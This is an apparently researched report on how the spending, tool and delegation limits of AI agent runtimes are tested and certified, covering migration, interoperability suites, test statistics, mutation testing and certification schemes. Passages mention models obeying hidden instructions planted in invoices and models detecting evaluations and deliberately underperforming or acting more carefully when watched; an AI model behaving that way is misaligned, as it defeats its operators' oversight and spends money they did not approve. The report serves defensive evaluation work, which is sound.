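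- **A payment in progress.** The new runtime sends unfinished calls again or marks them as timed out. If a $50 payment had already gone through, sending it again pays twice, and marking it as timed out could leave the budget $50 too high. The test should pause the agent just after the payment service accepts a payment but before the reply arrives.
- **Two copies.** The draft doesn't make the token valid for one use only, and none of its steps shuts down the old agent for good. If two runtimes import the same file within 15 minutes, each copy may think it has $80. The second import should fail.
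- **An altered file.** Anyone who changes the file can calculate a new checksum. The draft requires a signature on the token but doesn't require the token to cover the file's contents. The tester should change the remaining budget, recalculate the checksum and expect a refusal.
- **A forgotten instruction.** If the new model can read less text at once, the runtime removes the oldest messages. One of them might be the user's request not to pay a certain supplier until a dispute is over. The tester should put such a request at the start of a long conversation and see whether the agent still obeys it.

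A legitimate move could also fail at the checksum. Both runtimes have to calculate it from the same bytes, but the draft specifies "canonical JSON" without naming a standard for producing it. If one runtime sorts the fields differently, the checksums won't match and the new runtime must reject the file, which is safe but prevents the company from moving its agent.

### Compatible messages

Support for A2A does not show that an agent is portable, though a vendor may offer it as evidence. A2A lets agents on different runtimes exchange messages, and two runtimes can exchange tasks perfectly even though neither can export an agent's memory or a record of its spending. An agent's data can also move between two runtimes that have no protocol in common.

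A2A's Integration Test Kit, described in a2aproject's *ITK* (2026), tests the first property. The kit starts a group of agents built with different SDKs and versions, then sends the first agent an instruction with further instructions nested inside it. That agent carries out its part, looks up the next agent's card and forwards the rest. After the last agent finishes, the replies travel back along the chain, and the kit checks that the trace includes every step.

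The kit plans the route so that every agent calls every other agent exactly once. With three agents there are 3 × 2 = 6 connections, and one possible route is 1→2→3→1→3→2→1. Testing both directions matters because an agent may be able to send messages to another but not understand messages from it. Each scenario runs the route over one transport, then repeats it over the other transports. Because one broken connection can interrupt the whole chain, the kit can also test connections individually.

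In May 2026, the kit had stable agents for versions 0.3 and 1.0 in Python and Go only. Counting a development version of one SDK, it had five agents and 20 connections. Java and .NET had placeholders, and Rust had nothing yet. Checking errors, validating Agent Cards and testing the methods that retrieve or list tasks were still on the project's list of future work, so a pass at that time showed mainly that valid messages arrived. The separate Technology Compatibility Kit better fits the Agentic AI Foundation's description of this kit as the closest thing A2A has to a conformance suite.

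Version 1.0 made this testing more urgent because it changed so much. Besides the new card layout, method names and task states described earlier, it renamed the role "user" to "ROLE_USER". It also removed the "kind" label that identified part of a message as text, a file or data, so software now has to infer the type from which field is present. The SDKs didn't all change at once. The JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification, so companies have had to run both versions together.

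*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* tests how well the two versions mix, using the Python SDK.

| | Server 0.3 | Server 1.0, default settings | Server 1.0, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 0.3 | Works | Fails | Works |
| Client 1.0 | Works | Works | Works |

The one failure happens with the server's default settings. To prevent it, the operator has to both switch on compatibility in the server's code and list version 0.3 in the Agent Card. Changing the card on the server may not be enough, because some platforms keep their own copy. Gemini Enterprise, for example, stores the card when a company registers an agent, so somebody has to update it there too.

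The test used only one transport, although *A2A Python SDK* lists compatibility with 0.3 for all three. Its agent always returns the same greeting, so the test didn't cover the messages that matter most for limits. One of these is the task state "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED", which means the agent has stopped until it gets a credential or a person's approval. If a translation layer turned this state into "working", the other side might wait forever. If the layer turned it into "completed", the other side might record a payment that nobody had approved. A tester should send each state through the translation in both directions.

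### Two hashes for one record

Audit records have to remain verifiable after a move. Suppose the old runtime recorded a manager's approval of a payment and the new one made the payment. An auditor needs to connect the two records, and one way is for the payment record to include a hash of the approval record. This works only if both runtimes calculate the same hash from the same record.

In *Agent Accountability*, an individual Internet-Draft from July, Mih (2026) reports a case in which data and limits often didn't survive the move. Two independently written programs processed the same test vectors and agreed on only a minority of them. Declared differences in the rules explained every disagreement and every unexpected agreement. Mih traces what remained to a precondition that neither side had stated.

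Mih doesn't give the number of test vectors or the number of agreements, so readers can't calculate an agreement rate from the draft. The rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because test vectors usually include many awkward cases. Two programs could disagree on most of them and still agree on nearly all ordinary invoices.

The draft's example of the problem is more useful. Both programs use the same standard to put a record's fields in order and the same hash function, but their hashes are certain to match only if the record avoids three kinds of content:

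- **Fields that one program excludes.** One might leave a routing note out of the hash while the other includes it.
- **Empty fields.** One treats an empty note as if it weren't there, and the other hashes it as an empty value.
- **Risky numbers.** One refuses decimals and very large whole numbers, while the other hashes them.

The last difference can cause a false match. Many programs store JSON numbers in a form that is reliable for whole numbers only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. An invoice numbered 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992, the number of a different invoice. If the two records were otherwise identical, they would have the same hash, and an approval for one invoice could appear to cover the other. A program that rejects numbers above the limit avoids this, but a test with only smaller invoice numbers wouldn't distinguish it from a program that changes them.

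Mih therefore requires a claim of agreement to state all its preconditions and to include vectors that a correct program must refuse. It also counts agreement as a failure when both programs accept a record that the rules require them to refuse. The round trip in which both runtimes ignored the same field had this fault.

The draft applies the same principle to words. Suppose the old runtime records an approval as "granted", and the new one has an official list that translates "granted" into "authorized". If a record contains "approved", which isn't on the list, the verifier must not treat it as equivalent. Mih writes that the unknown is "tolerated as content and rejected as evidence". The auditor can keep the record but can't use it to justify the payment. To confirm that the unlisted word caused the refusal, the tester changes it to "granted" and checks that the verifier now accepts the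 record.

Mih leaves much of this method to later versions, including the format for declaring which records belong together, the procedure for generating combined tests and the structure of the registries. Until then, the company should keep the old records in their original form, along with the public keys and software needed to verify them. If the new runtime converts the records and calculates new hashes, those hashes will match the converted records even if the conversion changed an amount.

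## What does a pass prove when there is no shared benchmark?

Suppose the company asks two vendors for test results before it moves the invoice agent. Both report a perfect score, but each wrote its own test suite. The company can't tell from these scores which runtime is safer, or whether either would block the payments the company wants to prevent.

### Five projects and their suites

Besides the suites for MCP, A2A and Microsoft's toolkit, several small projects have published conformance rules. ACGP's *Conformance* (2026) belongs to a protocol that scores an agent's proposed actions, then allows, escalates or blocks them. Agent Identity Protocol checks tool calls against a policy, and AEGIS (2026) sets rules for agents' identity and authority. UIAP (2026) covers agents that operate web pages, and Ardur's *MCEP Conformance Profiles v0.1* covers delegation and budgets. These documents are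 evidence that the suites exist or are planned, but not that any product is safe.

| Project | Who wrote the tests | What the levels mean | Results listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGP | The project | "Standard" requires a 100% pass on one suite. A "Safety-Critical" level exists in draft, but nobody may claim it yet. | Only a sample report, which gives an invented product 87 out of 87 |
| Agent Identity Protocol | The project and its contributors | Five levels, from "Basic" (lists of permitted tools) to "Server" (policy checks over a network) | One, for the project's own proxy |
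| AEGIS | Nobody yet; there is only a checklist | One level, "Full Conformance", which requires every mandatory item on the checklist | None |
| UIAP | The project | Separate profiles for different roles, such as publishing a page's state or enforcing policy | Only a sample report on an invented product |
| Ardur (MCEP) | The project | Three levels, each including the one below, and an optional extension | None; in April 2026 the test files were not in the public repository |

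None of the five projects lists a result from an outside team, although one may have run a suite without the project recording it. AEGIS advises buyers to treat a supplier's self-assessment as indicative, not authoritative.

The level names give little help in comparing products. ACGP requires a "Standard" runtime to keep its logs for at least 90 days, but ACGP's list of required capabilities doesn't include delegation, which Microsoft's "Standard" level tests. In van Bussel's file format, "standard" describes how a runtime handles an import when the runtime lacks a required feature. The meaning of ACGP's label may also change, because the maintainers expect to consider stricter rules on encryption and access control before the stable release.

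The label "Full" is also ambiguous. In Agent Identity Protocol, it is the second of five levels and doesn't cover human approval, while in AEGIS it means meeting every mandatory rule in the specification.

At every MCEP level, an operator can choose a mode that records violations but lets the actions go ahead, so a high level may not mean that the runtime blocks anything. A buyer therefore needs to know which mode the vendor tested and which mode the product uses by default.

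None of the five lists tests for all four limits on the invoice agent. MCEP has a test in which sub-agents together reserve more than their parent's share of a budget, which is close to the example of two sub-agents with $300 each. But none of its 23 listed tests covers the depth limit. Agent Identity Protocol tests the list of permitted tools. It also tests credential expiry, at a level still in development, but lists no test of total spending. AEGIS has rules on depth and expiry, but its test suite is planned for a later version.

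### What 76 refusals establish

Even a relevant test supports only a limited claim. Muruaga's delegation tests, described earlier, included 76 forbidden cases, and his software refused them all. Suppose the cases were independent random draws from the attempts the software will face. The earlier formula for clean trials then gives a 95% upper limit on *p*, the share of those attempts that would succeed:

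*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/76) ≈ 0.039

So the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.9%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero, but 76 refusals are too few to show it.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, states the principle as "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". One of its tests found no false alarms in 20 cases, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. The test passed because that limit was below the 20% tolerance the paper had set in advance, though 20% would be far too high for payments.

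Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a clean result should change a buyer's mind. Suppose a runtime is either bad, with failure rate *b*, or good, with failure rate *g*. After *n* cases without a failure, the buyer should multiply the odds that it is bad by

[(1 − *b*)/(1 − *g*)]ⁿ

With 76 cases, *b* = 5% and *g* = 0.5%, this factor is about 0.03, so the result is strong evidence against a 5% failure rate. With *b* = 0.1% and *g* = 0.01%, the factor is 0.93, and the buyer has learned almost nothing. Yet a runtime with a 0.1% failure rate would let through about ten of every 10,000 forbidden requests. Kaur calculates that 2,995 clean cases are needed to bring the 95% upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%.

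### Why hand-picked cases break the calculation

Muruaga chose the 76 cases rather than drawing them at random, and his 99 scenarios cover 20 categories of attack. Cases in the same category probably tend to succeed or fail together. If the gateway correctly refuses one expired grant, for example, it will probably refuse another, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Kaur uses a standard correction for correlated cases. If each group has *m* cases on average, and the correlation between cases in a group is *ρ*, *n* cases provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If the 76 forbidden cases cover all 20 categories, *m* is 3.8.

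| Correlation within a category | Equivalent independent cases | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation, and nobody has measured the correlation here. But the limit could be more than three times the result of the simple calculation.

The test cases may also differ from those the runtime will handle. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another set, unless something links the two. Kaur also compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the tests are unlike real attacks.

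Ordinary use can be sampled at random. The company could draw 1,000 actions this way from the invoice agent's past work and sort any failures by kind. If five kinds of failure appeared exactly once each, a standard estimate of the chance that the next action shows a new kind is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits for this chance that hold even if the tester checks the results after every case and decides when to stop. Its demonstration repeatedly draws 3,000 sessions from a known set of 4,961, so each limit can be compared with the true figure.

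Random sampling is weak evidence of how well a system resists an attacker, who looks for the worst case, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier. If a gateway wrongly allows one of every 10,000 possible requests, a random sample of 76 requests has less than a 1% chance of including a failure.

### Results that change between runs and versions

A language model can give different results in identical tests. In Muruaga's tests with AgentDojo, agents under the strictest settings completed an average of 56.5% of the tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The standard deviation over three runs was 5.2 percentage points, so if two products were each tested once, a small difference in their scores would be weak evidence that one was better.

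ACGP supplies fixed scores in its test vectors, which takes the model out of the test. This is a good way to check how a runtime uses the scores, but it doesn't show whether a live model would score a dangerous payment correctly. If a test fluctuates between pass and fail, UIAP marks it as invalid, and a product with an invalid result on a required test fails the profile.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) take a third approach in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, which examines how well test suites catch faults in multi-agent systems. They run each test three times and accept the majority result. This reduces false alarms when they compare two versions of a system, but it is a poor rule for testing a safety limit. If a fault causes a forbidden call in 30% of runs, the majority rule will catch it only 22% of the time, while counting any forbidden call as a failure would catch it 66%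 of the time.

Changing the configuration can also invalidate a result. Muruaga's system relies on a list of forbidden action combinations, and he tested it on Agent Security Bench with a complete list and an incomplete one. None of the 200 attacks in the "disruptive" group succeeded with the complete list, but all 200 did with the incomplete one.

The choice of model matters too, at least for limits that depend on the model. Muruaga cites a contest in which 13 leading models obeyed hidden instructions in 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks. He also cites a benchmark in which six leading models did so in 13% to 43% of attacks. The tests differ, so these figures don't show that the second group is weaker, and a vendor could quote whichever test suits its product.

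ACGP requires no new certification after a patch, the smallest kind of version change. This saves effort, but a patch can change the line of code that compares a payment with the budget. The company should rerun the forbidden cases after any change to the runtime, the policy or the model. Rerunning them takes little time for limits in code.

### Tests that developers and models recognise

When a test suite is public, developers can fit their software to it, even by accident. One of Agent Identity Protocol's sample tests permits a tool called "read_file" and expects the software to block "delete_file". Software that blocks only tools with "delete" in their names would pass, but it would let through "erase_file", which isn't on the permitted list. A tester can catch this by using tool names that the developers haven't seen.

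A language model can also pass a public test because the test was in its training data. It might then refuse the hidden instruction in a published invoice but follow a reworded one. Kaur recommends keeping some tests secret and publishing the difference between success rates for known and new attacks. If the company has only a public suite, it can at least rewrite the cases with its own suppliers, amounts and wording.

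A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen that test before. An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for $500.01, for example, could easily give the test away. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they detect, and that a clean result is then weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. The same problem arises if a model behaves more carefully in tests than in ordinary work.

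For a limit in code, the tester can avoid this problem by sending the forbidden call straight to the runtime, so the model's guess doesn't affect the result. This doesn't work for a limit in the prompt, so there the tester should use realistic invoices and compare the results with those from a version openly labeled as a test. A difference would show that the model responds to signs that it is being tested, but no difference wouldn't prove that the realistic version fooled it.

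### Wrong expected answers

A test can also use the wrong criterion for a pass. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports 60 trials in which a program crashed partway through an action and then recovered. Every trial returned "success", but the records showed that some actions had happened twice. A test that relied only on the program's own message would have passed all 60.

ACGP's documentation appears to give the wrong expected answer for one sample test. The test has scores of 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.89, with weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. Their weighted average is 0.8860, but the expected answer is 0.8825, and the allowed error is only 0.0001. A runtime that calculates the average correctly would fail, unless the formula includes a step that the sample doesn't show. The actual test files may have the right number.

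An attack that fails against a protected system may also fail without the protection. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker tries to remove a user from the simulated Slack workspace. The attack succeeded 0% of the time both with and without his limits, so this result is no evidence that the limits work. Each attack needs to succeed at least once on an unprotected copy before its failure on the protected one counts as evidence.

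Developers can test whether the expected answers are correct. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes a checker that detects when software changes the meaning of an MCP message. The checker passed all 48 cases that its developers wrote alongside it. They then tested it on 12 new faults and 12 harmless changes. It accepted every harmless change but missed one fault, in which two pieces of text had swapped places. After they repaired it, the checker caught all 12 faults in another new set.

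### Deliberately broken copies

People who test their own design tend to test for mistakes they have already thought of. Agent Identity Protocol asks contributors to check that the project's own proxy passes any test they add. This helps catch errors in new tests, but it could also discourage contributors from adding tests that expose faults in the proxy. MCP's suite more usefully requires each new test to fail on a deliberately broken implementation.

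Testers can apply the same idea to a whole suite. They make copies of a working implementation, seed each copy with one fault, and count how many faults the suite catches. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

Small trials of this kind often give perfect results. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) reports that its checks caught seven out of seven faults, *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* reports five out of five, and *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports 24 out of 24. In each case, the people who wrote the paper also chose the faults.

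Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, asked an outsider to choose the faults instead. Their software rebuilds an agent's chat window from messages that may arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. They first checked, as is usual, that correct software passes the suite and badly broken software fails. The correct version passed all 11 tests and the broken one failed eight, so the suite looked sound.

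They then removed only the code that ignores repeated messages, and this version also passed all 11 tests. It still had a second safeguard, which rejected messages with an old sequence number. Every repeated message in the tests had an old number, so the second safeguard rejected them all and the tests didn't reveal the missing code. A repeated message without a sequence number would have got through.

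After adding a test with such a message, Xu and Tao froze the suite. The outsider, who hadn't seen the test inputs, specified ten new faults, and the suite caught five of them. Three of the missed faults made no difference on any of the test inputs. The other two corrupted the software's internal data, but no test checked anything the damage affected. Xu and Tao then added five tests, and the suite caught all ten faults. They don't count this as a second measurement, because they designed the new tests knowing which faults the suite had missed. They also warn that the outsider chose difficult faults, so five out of ten isn't an estimate of how often the suite would catch ordinary mistakes.

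Kahani and Bagherzadeh used a much larger set of 1,084 faults in ten systems of cooperating agents. They judged each test suite partly by whether it revealed a forbidden tool call. A suite that tried every agent, tool, restriction and handoff scored 1.000 on this measure, while the best of three more ordinary suites scored 0.559. Those three were worst at detecting the removal of a restriction, which they caught only 19% to 28% of the time. The tool stays blocked here even after the removal, so these misses don't mean that a forbidden call got through. But they do mean that these suites would usually miss a rule deleted by mistake.

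### An example with 20 faults

Suppose the invoice company asks an outside engineer to make 20 broken copies of its runtime, each with one fault. The company's suite passes the original runtime and catches 16 of the broken copies, or 80%. It misses these four:

| Missed fault | Why the suite missed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two payments that arrive together both use the old balance. | No test sends two payments at once. | Send two at once. |
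| The spending total leaves out payments in foreign currencies. | Every test pays in dollars. | Pay in euros as well. |
| The runtime confirms a revocation but doesn't apply it. | The test looks only for the confirmation. | Try to pay afterwards. |
| The log names the wrong person as the approver. | The test checks only that a log entry exists. | Compare the entry with the approver's identity. |

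The tester needs new inputs to catch the first two misses and must examine different evidence to catch the last two. More tests of ordinary dollar payments wouldn't catch any of them.

The catch rate affects how much a pass is worth. Say that before testing a new runtime, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a serious fault. If the suite catches 80% of such faults and never fails a sound runtime, then after a pass the chance of a fault is

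(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

With a suite that catches only 50% of faults, a runtime that passes would still have a 33% chance of being faulty. Both vendors' runtimes could have perfect scores, yet one could be twice as likely as the other to be faulty.

The 80% is uncertain. If the 20 faults were a random sample of those developers make, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be about 56% to 94%. Even a suite that caught all 20 could still miss 14% of faults. After repairing its suite, the company needs a new set of faults, preferably from another engineer, to measure the improvement.

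### The case for and against a common benchmark

A common benchmark would allow direct comparisons. Muruaga tested his system and a competitor, Progent, on AgentDojo with the same model. Neither system let any attack succeed in the areas where the two could be compared. With Progent, agents completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Muruaga's system. A buyer can conclude that the two systems interfere with legitimate work to a similar degree, but couldn't make such a comparison between an ACGP pass and an Agent Identity Protocol pass.

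The main objection to a shared benchmark is that the designs are still changing. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's terminology and governance as "still stabilizing", though it also argues that interoperability depends on lasting processes for conformance and change control. The July version of MCP, for example, would have made obsolete any benchmark test that relied on sessions. A benchmark that buyers trusted could also have discouraged that change.

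A benchmark based on one project's design could be unfair to others. AEGIS requires an agent's identity to have four separate parts, and ACGP requires particular scores. A runtime with neither feature would fail a benchmark based on either design, even if it reliably enforced a $500 limit.

This is a good argument against standardising the mechanism but a much weaker one against standardising the outcome. "The ledger never shows more than $500" applies to a runtime with signed grants, a shared counter or any other design. It would also have remained valid after sessions were removed from MCP.

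Another objection is that developers would optimise for a shared benchmark. They already optimise for their own test suites, but a shared one would increase the reward for doing so and could leave many products with the same blind spots. The comparison with Progent also shows how quickly a fixed set of attacks can stop being useful, because once two systems both score 0%, the test can't show which is safer. Secret cases and new attacks would help, though somebody would have to keep producing them.

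On balance, a small benchmark of outcomes seems worth having now, while a standard for how runtimes must work internally seems premature.

### What the benchmark would contain

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claims | Exact limits on tools, spending, depth and time, with added tests of revocation, restarts and moves between runtimes |
| Adapter | A short public program that connects each runtime to the tests, so that others can check that it doesn't add protections of its own |
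| Paired cases | A permitted action shortly before each forbidden one, and enough ordinary work to measure wrongful refusals |
| Evidence | A dummy payment service and a clock that the runtime can't alter |
| Public and secret cases | A public set for developers, and a secret set with new names, amounts and sequences that testers replace regularly |
| Attack campaigns | Attackers who study the runtime and adapt, with the same time and information for each product |
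| Seeded faults | Broken copies from people who didn't write the tests, plus harmless variants that should pass |
| Verdicts | Pass, fail and "not enough evidence", with the last never counting as a pass |

The attack campaigns could provide more information per trial than a long list of fixed cases. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign would break 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is bad by nine. If the campaign would instead break 85% of good systems, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. The benchmark's organisers would therefore need to try each campaign on runtimes they know are weak and on others they have good reason to think are strong.

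Kaur also explains that a campaign counts as one trial, however many requests the attacker sends, because each request depends on the results of earlier ones. A failed campaign of 100 requests therefore doesn't count as 100 independent refusals.

Every result should name the versions of the runtime, policy, model and benchmark, and say whether the runtime was blocking violations or only recording them. It should list missed violations and wrongful refusals separately, without an overall score. For 76 refusals like Muruaga's, the entry could read: "There were no failures in 76 hand-picked cases from 20 categories. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3.9% if all the cases are independent, or 13.9% if cases in the same category always pass or fail together. We have not established a limit for an attacker who chooses the case."

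## Who checks the claims, and what is a certificate worth?

A vendor that runs its own tests has little reason to publish a result as unflattering as that last one. The results a buyer sees depend on who ran the tests, who paid for them and who decided what to publish.

### Four ways to back a claim

In a self-declaration, the vendor checks its own product and announces the result. For example, Microsoft assessed its Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) against a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and reports that the toolkit meets all 25 requirements. It helps a little that another body wrote the requirements, but Microsoft decided what counted as meeting them.

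The owner of a public registry can list vendors' claims with evidence of a test run, as AGT's maintainers do. A protocol body can also judge implementations itself, as MCP's SDK Working Group does when it assigns SDKs to tiers and demotes them. A separate firm can also audit the product, as with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

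| | Self-declaration | AGT registry | MCP SDK tiers | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests? | The vendor, or a body whose checklist it borrows | The AGT project | MCP's contributors | AIUC |
| Who runs them? | The vendor | The vendor | The SDK's maintainers and the protocol project | AIUC tests the agent, and an auditor examines the evidence |
| Who pays? | The vendor | The vendor | Mostly the maintainers, in working time | The vendor |
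| Who sees failures? | The vendor | The vendor | Anyone, for official SDKs | The vendor, AIUC and probably the auditor |
| Who can withdraw the claim? | The vendor | Presumably AGT's maintainers, though the procedure has no rule for it | The working group, under published rules | Presumably AIUC, which issues the certificate |

The MCP tiers have the clearest rule for withdrawal, but they apply to SDKs, so they can't settle a claim about the invoice runtime.

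### Registering a claim with Microsoft's toolkit

To join AGT's registry, a vendor runs the test suite for the level it wants and must pass every test. It then submits the names of its organisation and implementation, the level, a link to the test run and a contact reachable through GitHub. The vendor also needs at least one deployment, though Microsoft counts an evaluation as one.

The link is the most useful part, because a buyer can open it and see which tests ran. But a vendor with a private product may show the evidence only to the project's maintainers, under a confidentiality agreement. The buyer then has to trust that the maintainers read it carefully, and the procedure does not require them to repeat the run.

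The vendor also needs only one passing run and can leave out earlier failures. This matters mainly for tests whose results can vary with timing. Suppose a concurrency test catches a fault in nine runs out of ten. A vendor whose implementation has that fault and who runs the test 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one clean run to submit.

For the top level, Advanced, the vendor must add three pieces of evidence:

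- a measurement from security hardware that identifies the software that ran,
- proof that the signing key never left that hardware, and
- an anonymised audit log with at least one action that the runtime postponed or sent for further approval.

The hardware evidence is much harder to fake than a test report, but it may come from a staging system (a rehearsal copy of the live one). It also identifies the software without showing that the software's policy is right. A single approval record shows only that the approval step worked once.

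When Microsoft publishes version 2.0 of its specifications, old claims will stay valid for the specifications they covered. This is fair, because a new rule doesn't change the result of an old test. But the product changes too, and claims have no expiry date. Microsoft asks vendors to record the specification version but doesn't require the implementation version. The invoice runtime could therefore keep a "Standard" label from a test run several releases ago. A buyer should look for the release number in the linked run and compare it with the release on offer.

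A level may also depend on a combination of products. The registry lists Provedit at Standard, which requires a runtime to intercept every tool call. But Microsoft describes Provedit's product as a receiver that re-signs AGT's decisions into a log. Because it receives those decisions after AGT has made them, it can't intercept anything on its own. Presumably the claim covers Provedit's product and AGT together, and a buyer would be wrong to take the label to mean that the receiver blocks payments.

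Microsoft also maps its levels to laws. It suggests the Standard level for the EU AI Act's article on human oversight because the runtime sends certain decisions to a person for approval. But none of the 17 rules it lists for the three levels requires a person to be available to receive those decisions. Microsoft calls the mapping indicative and leaves the judgement to the buyer's lawyers, so passing a level does not establish legal compliance.

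### What AIUC-1 covers

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify.
2. AIUC looks for gaps in the agent's controls and helps the vendor close them.
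3. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and reports on it.
5. AIUC issues the certificate and tests the agent again every quarter, with a new audit each year.

Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, confirms that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. This review is an advantage over a test suite that only exchanges messages. For example, an auditor who reads the invoice runtime's configuration might find the permanent payment key left over from the overnight batches, which a test through the gateway would not reveal.

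AIUC issues the auditors' credentials. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by a security executive, contrasts this with ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, which works through accredited certification bodies. BSI, the British standards body, explains that a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that audit against ISO 42001. But ISO 42001 certifies an organisation's management system and doesn't test an agent, so the better-supervised certificate provides less evidence about whether a payment limit holds.

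Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows are in scope. The invoice vendor could get an assistant certified that only reads invoices, then put the badge on a website that also sells its invoice-paying agent.

Even an honestly stated scope can leave out the buyer's own settings. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs, the certified company, powers over three million voice agents for its customers, and that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. That is about one simulation for every 600 agents. The tests may be good evidence about the platform the agents share, but they can't cover every limit that customers have configured, such as the invoice company's $500 limit.

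Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), from a company that sells security testing, says the number 5,000 describes coverage across categories of attack and includes many variants of the same technique. If all 5,000 scenarios were independent and the agent passed every one, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.06%. If they were 100 variants each of 50 techniques, and the agent always passed or failed all variants of a technique together, the limit would be about 5.8%. Both figures also assume that every scenario is relevant, but a scenario in which the agent invents a refund policy provides no evidence about payments by sub-agents.

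Sources disagree about how much of the certificate depends on tests. Zeltser writes that documents alone can satisfy controls in the safety and society areas, while Mindgard lists safety among the areas where documents aren't enough. Both could be right about different controls. A buyer can check by asking what evidence supports each control that matters to them.

According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AI helps to run AIUC's tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. Somebody has to read the agent's answer to judge whether it invented a refund policy, while the ledger shows whether it kept to a spending limit.

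### Quarterly retests

Quarterly tests are clearly better than a registry entry that never expires, but a vendor that releases a new version every week will ship about 13 versions between tests.

The consequences of failing a retest are less clear. Mindgard reports that certificates last 12 months if the agent passes its quarterly tests, but that AIUC has no public procedure for failures or grace periods. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results.

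A public listing may not be enough to judge what a certificate is worth. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) records an AIUC-1 entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching. It gives the framework version and a date, 21 July 2025, but no agent version, test results or retest dates. If the certificate lasted 12 months, it needed renewing by July 2026. Alpharun may have renewed it on time, but a buyer would have to ask to find out.

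### Who loses money if a certificate is wrong?

AIUC writes the framework, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that issued them, so an agency that was too strict could lose customers.

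AIUC also helps close gaps, which adds to the problem because its testers may end up judging their own colleagues' advice. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. That is reassuring about the audit, but it doesn't cover the test attacks, because AIUC runs those.

The founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast episode whose host has invested in AIUC, Dattani argues that because insurers want to sell policies but also have to pay the claims, they avoid requirements that are needless or too lax. One of Kvist's examples is the fire insurance company Benjamin Franklin set up in Philadelphia in 1752, which created building codes and inspected houses. Kvist also told Fortune (2025) that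 passing the audit could earn agents better insurance terms, much as having airbags does for drivers.

This is a good argument for insurers who pay claims themselves, but AIUC apparently doesn't. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an underwriting agent for a licensed insurer and names Beazley as one partner. The insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy costs $100,000 and AIUC's commission is 15%. If the AI agent then causes a $1 million loss, the insurer pays $1 million, while AIUC risks at most its $15,000 commission on that policy. AIUC could also lose the insurer's business, which might matter more.

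The insurer therefore has the stronger reason to check whether AIUC's tests are any good. AIUC reports that its test results led "leading insurers" to offer cover for ElevenLabs' agents, which is some evidence that people with money at risk found the tests useful. But this is AIUC's own account, and one early policy is weak evidence of future losses.

Two gaps would remain even if AIUC paid every claim. First, insurance is optional, so AIUC faces no claim over a certified agent that has no policy. Second, an insurer needs to estimate the risk accurately more than it needs the risk to be low. It can profit from an agent that breaks its spending limit once a month if the premium is high enough. The invoice company wants to know whether the limit holds, which is different from whether it will be compensated for a breach.

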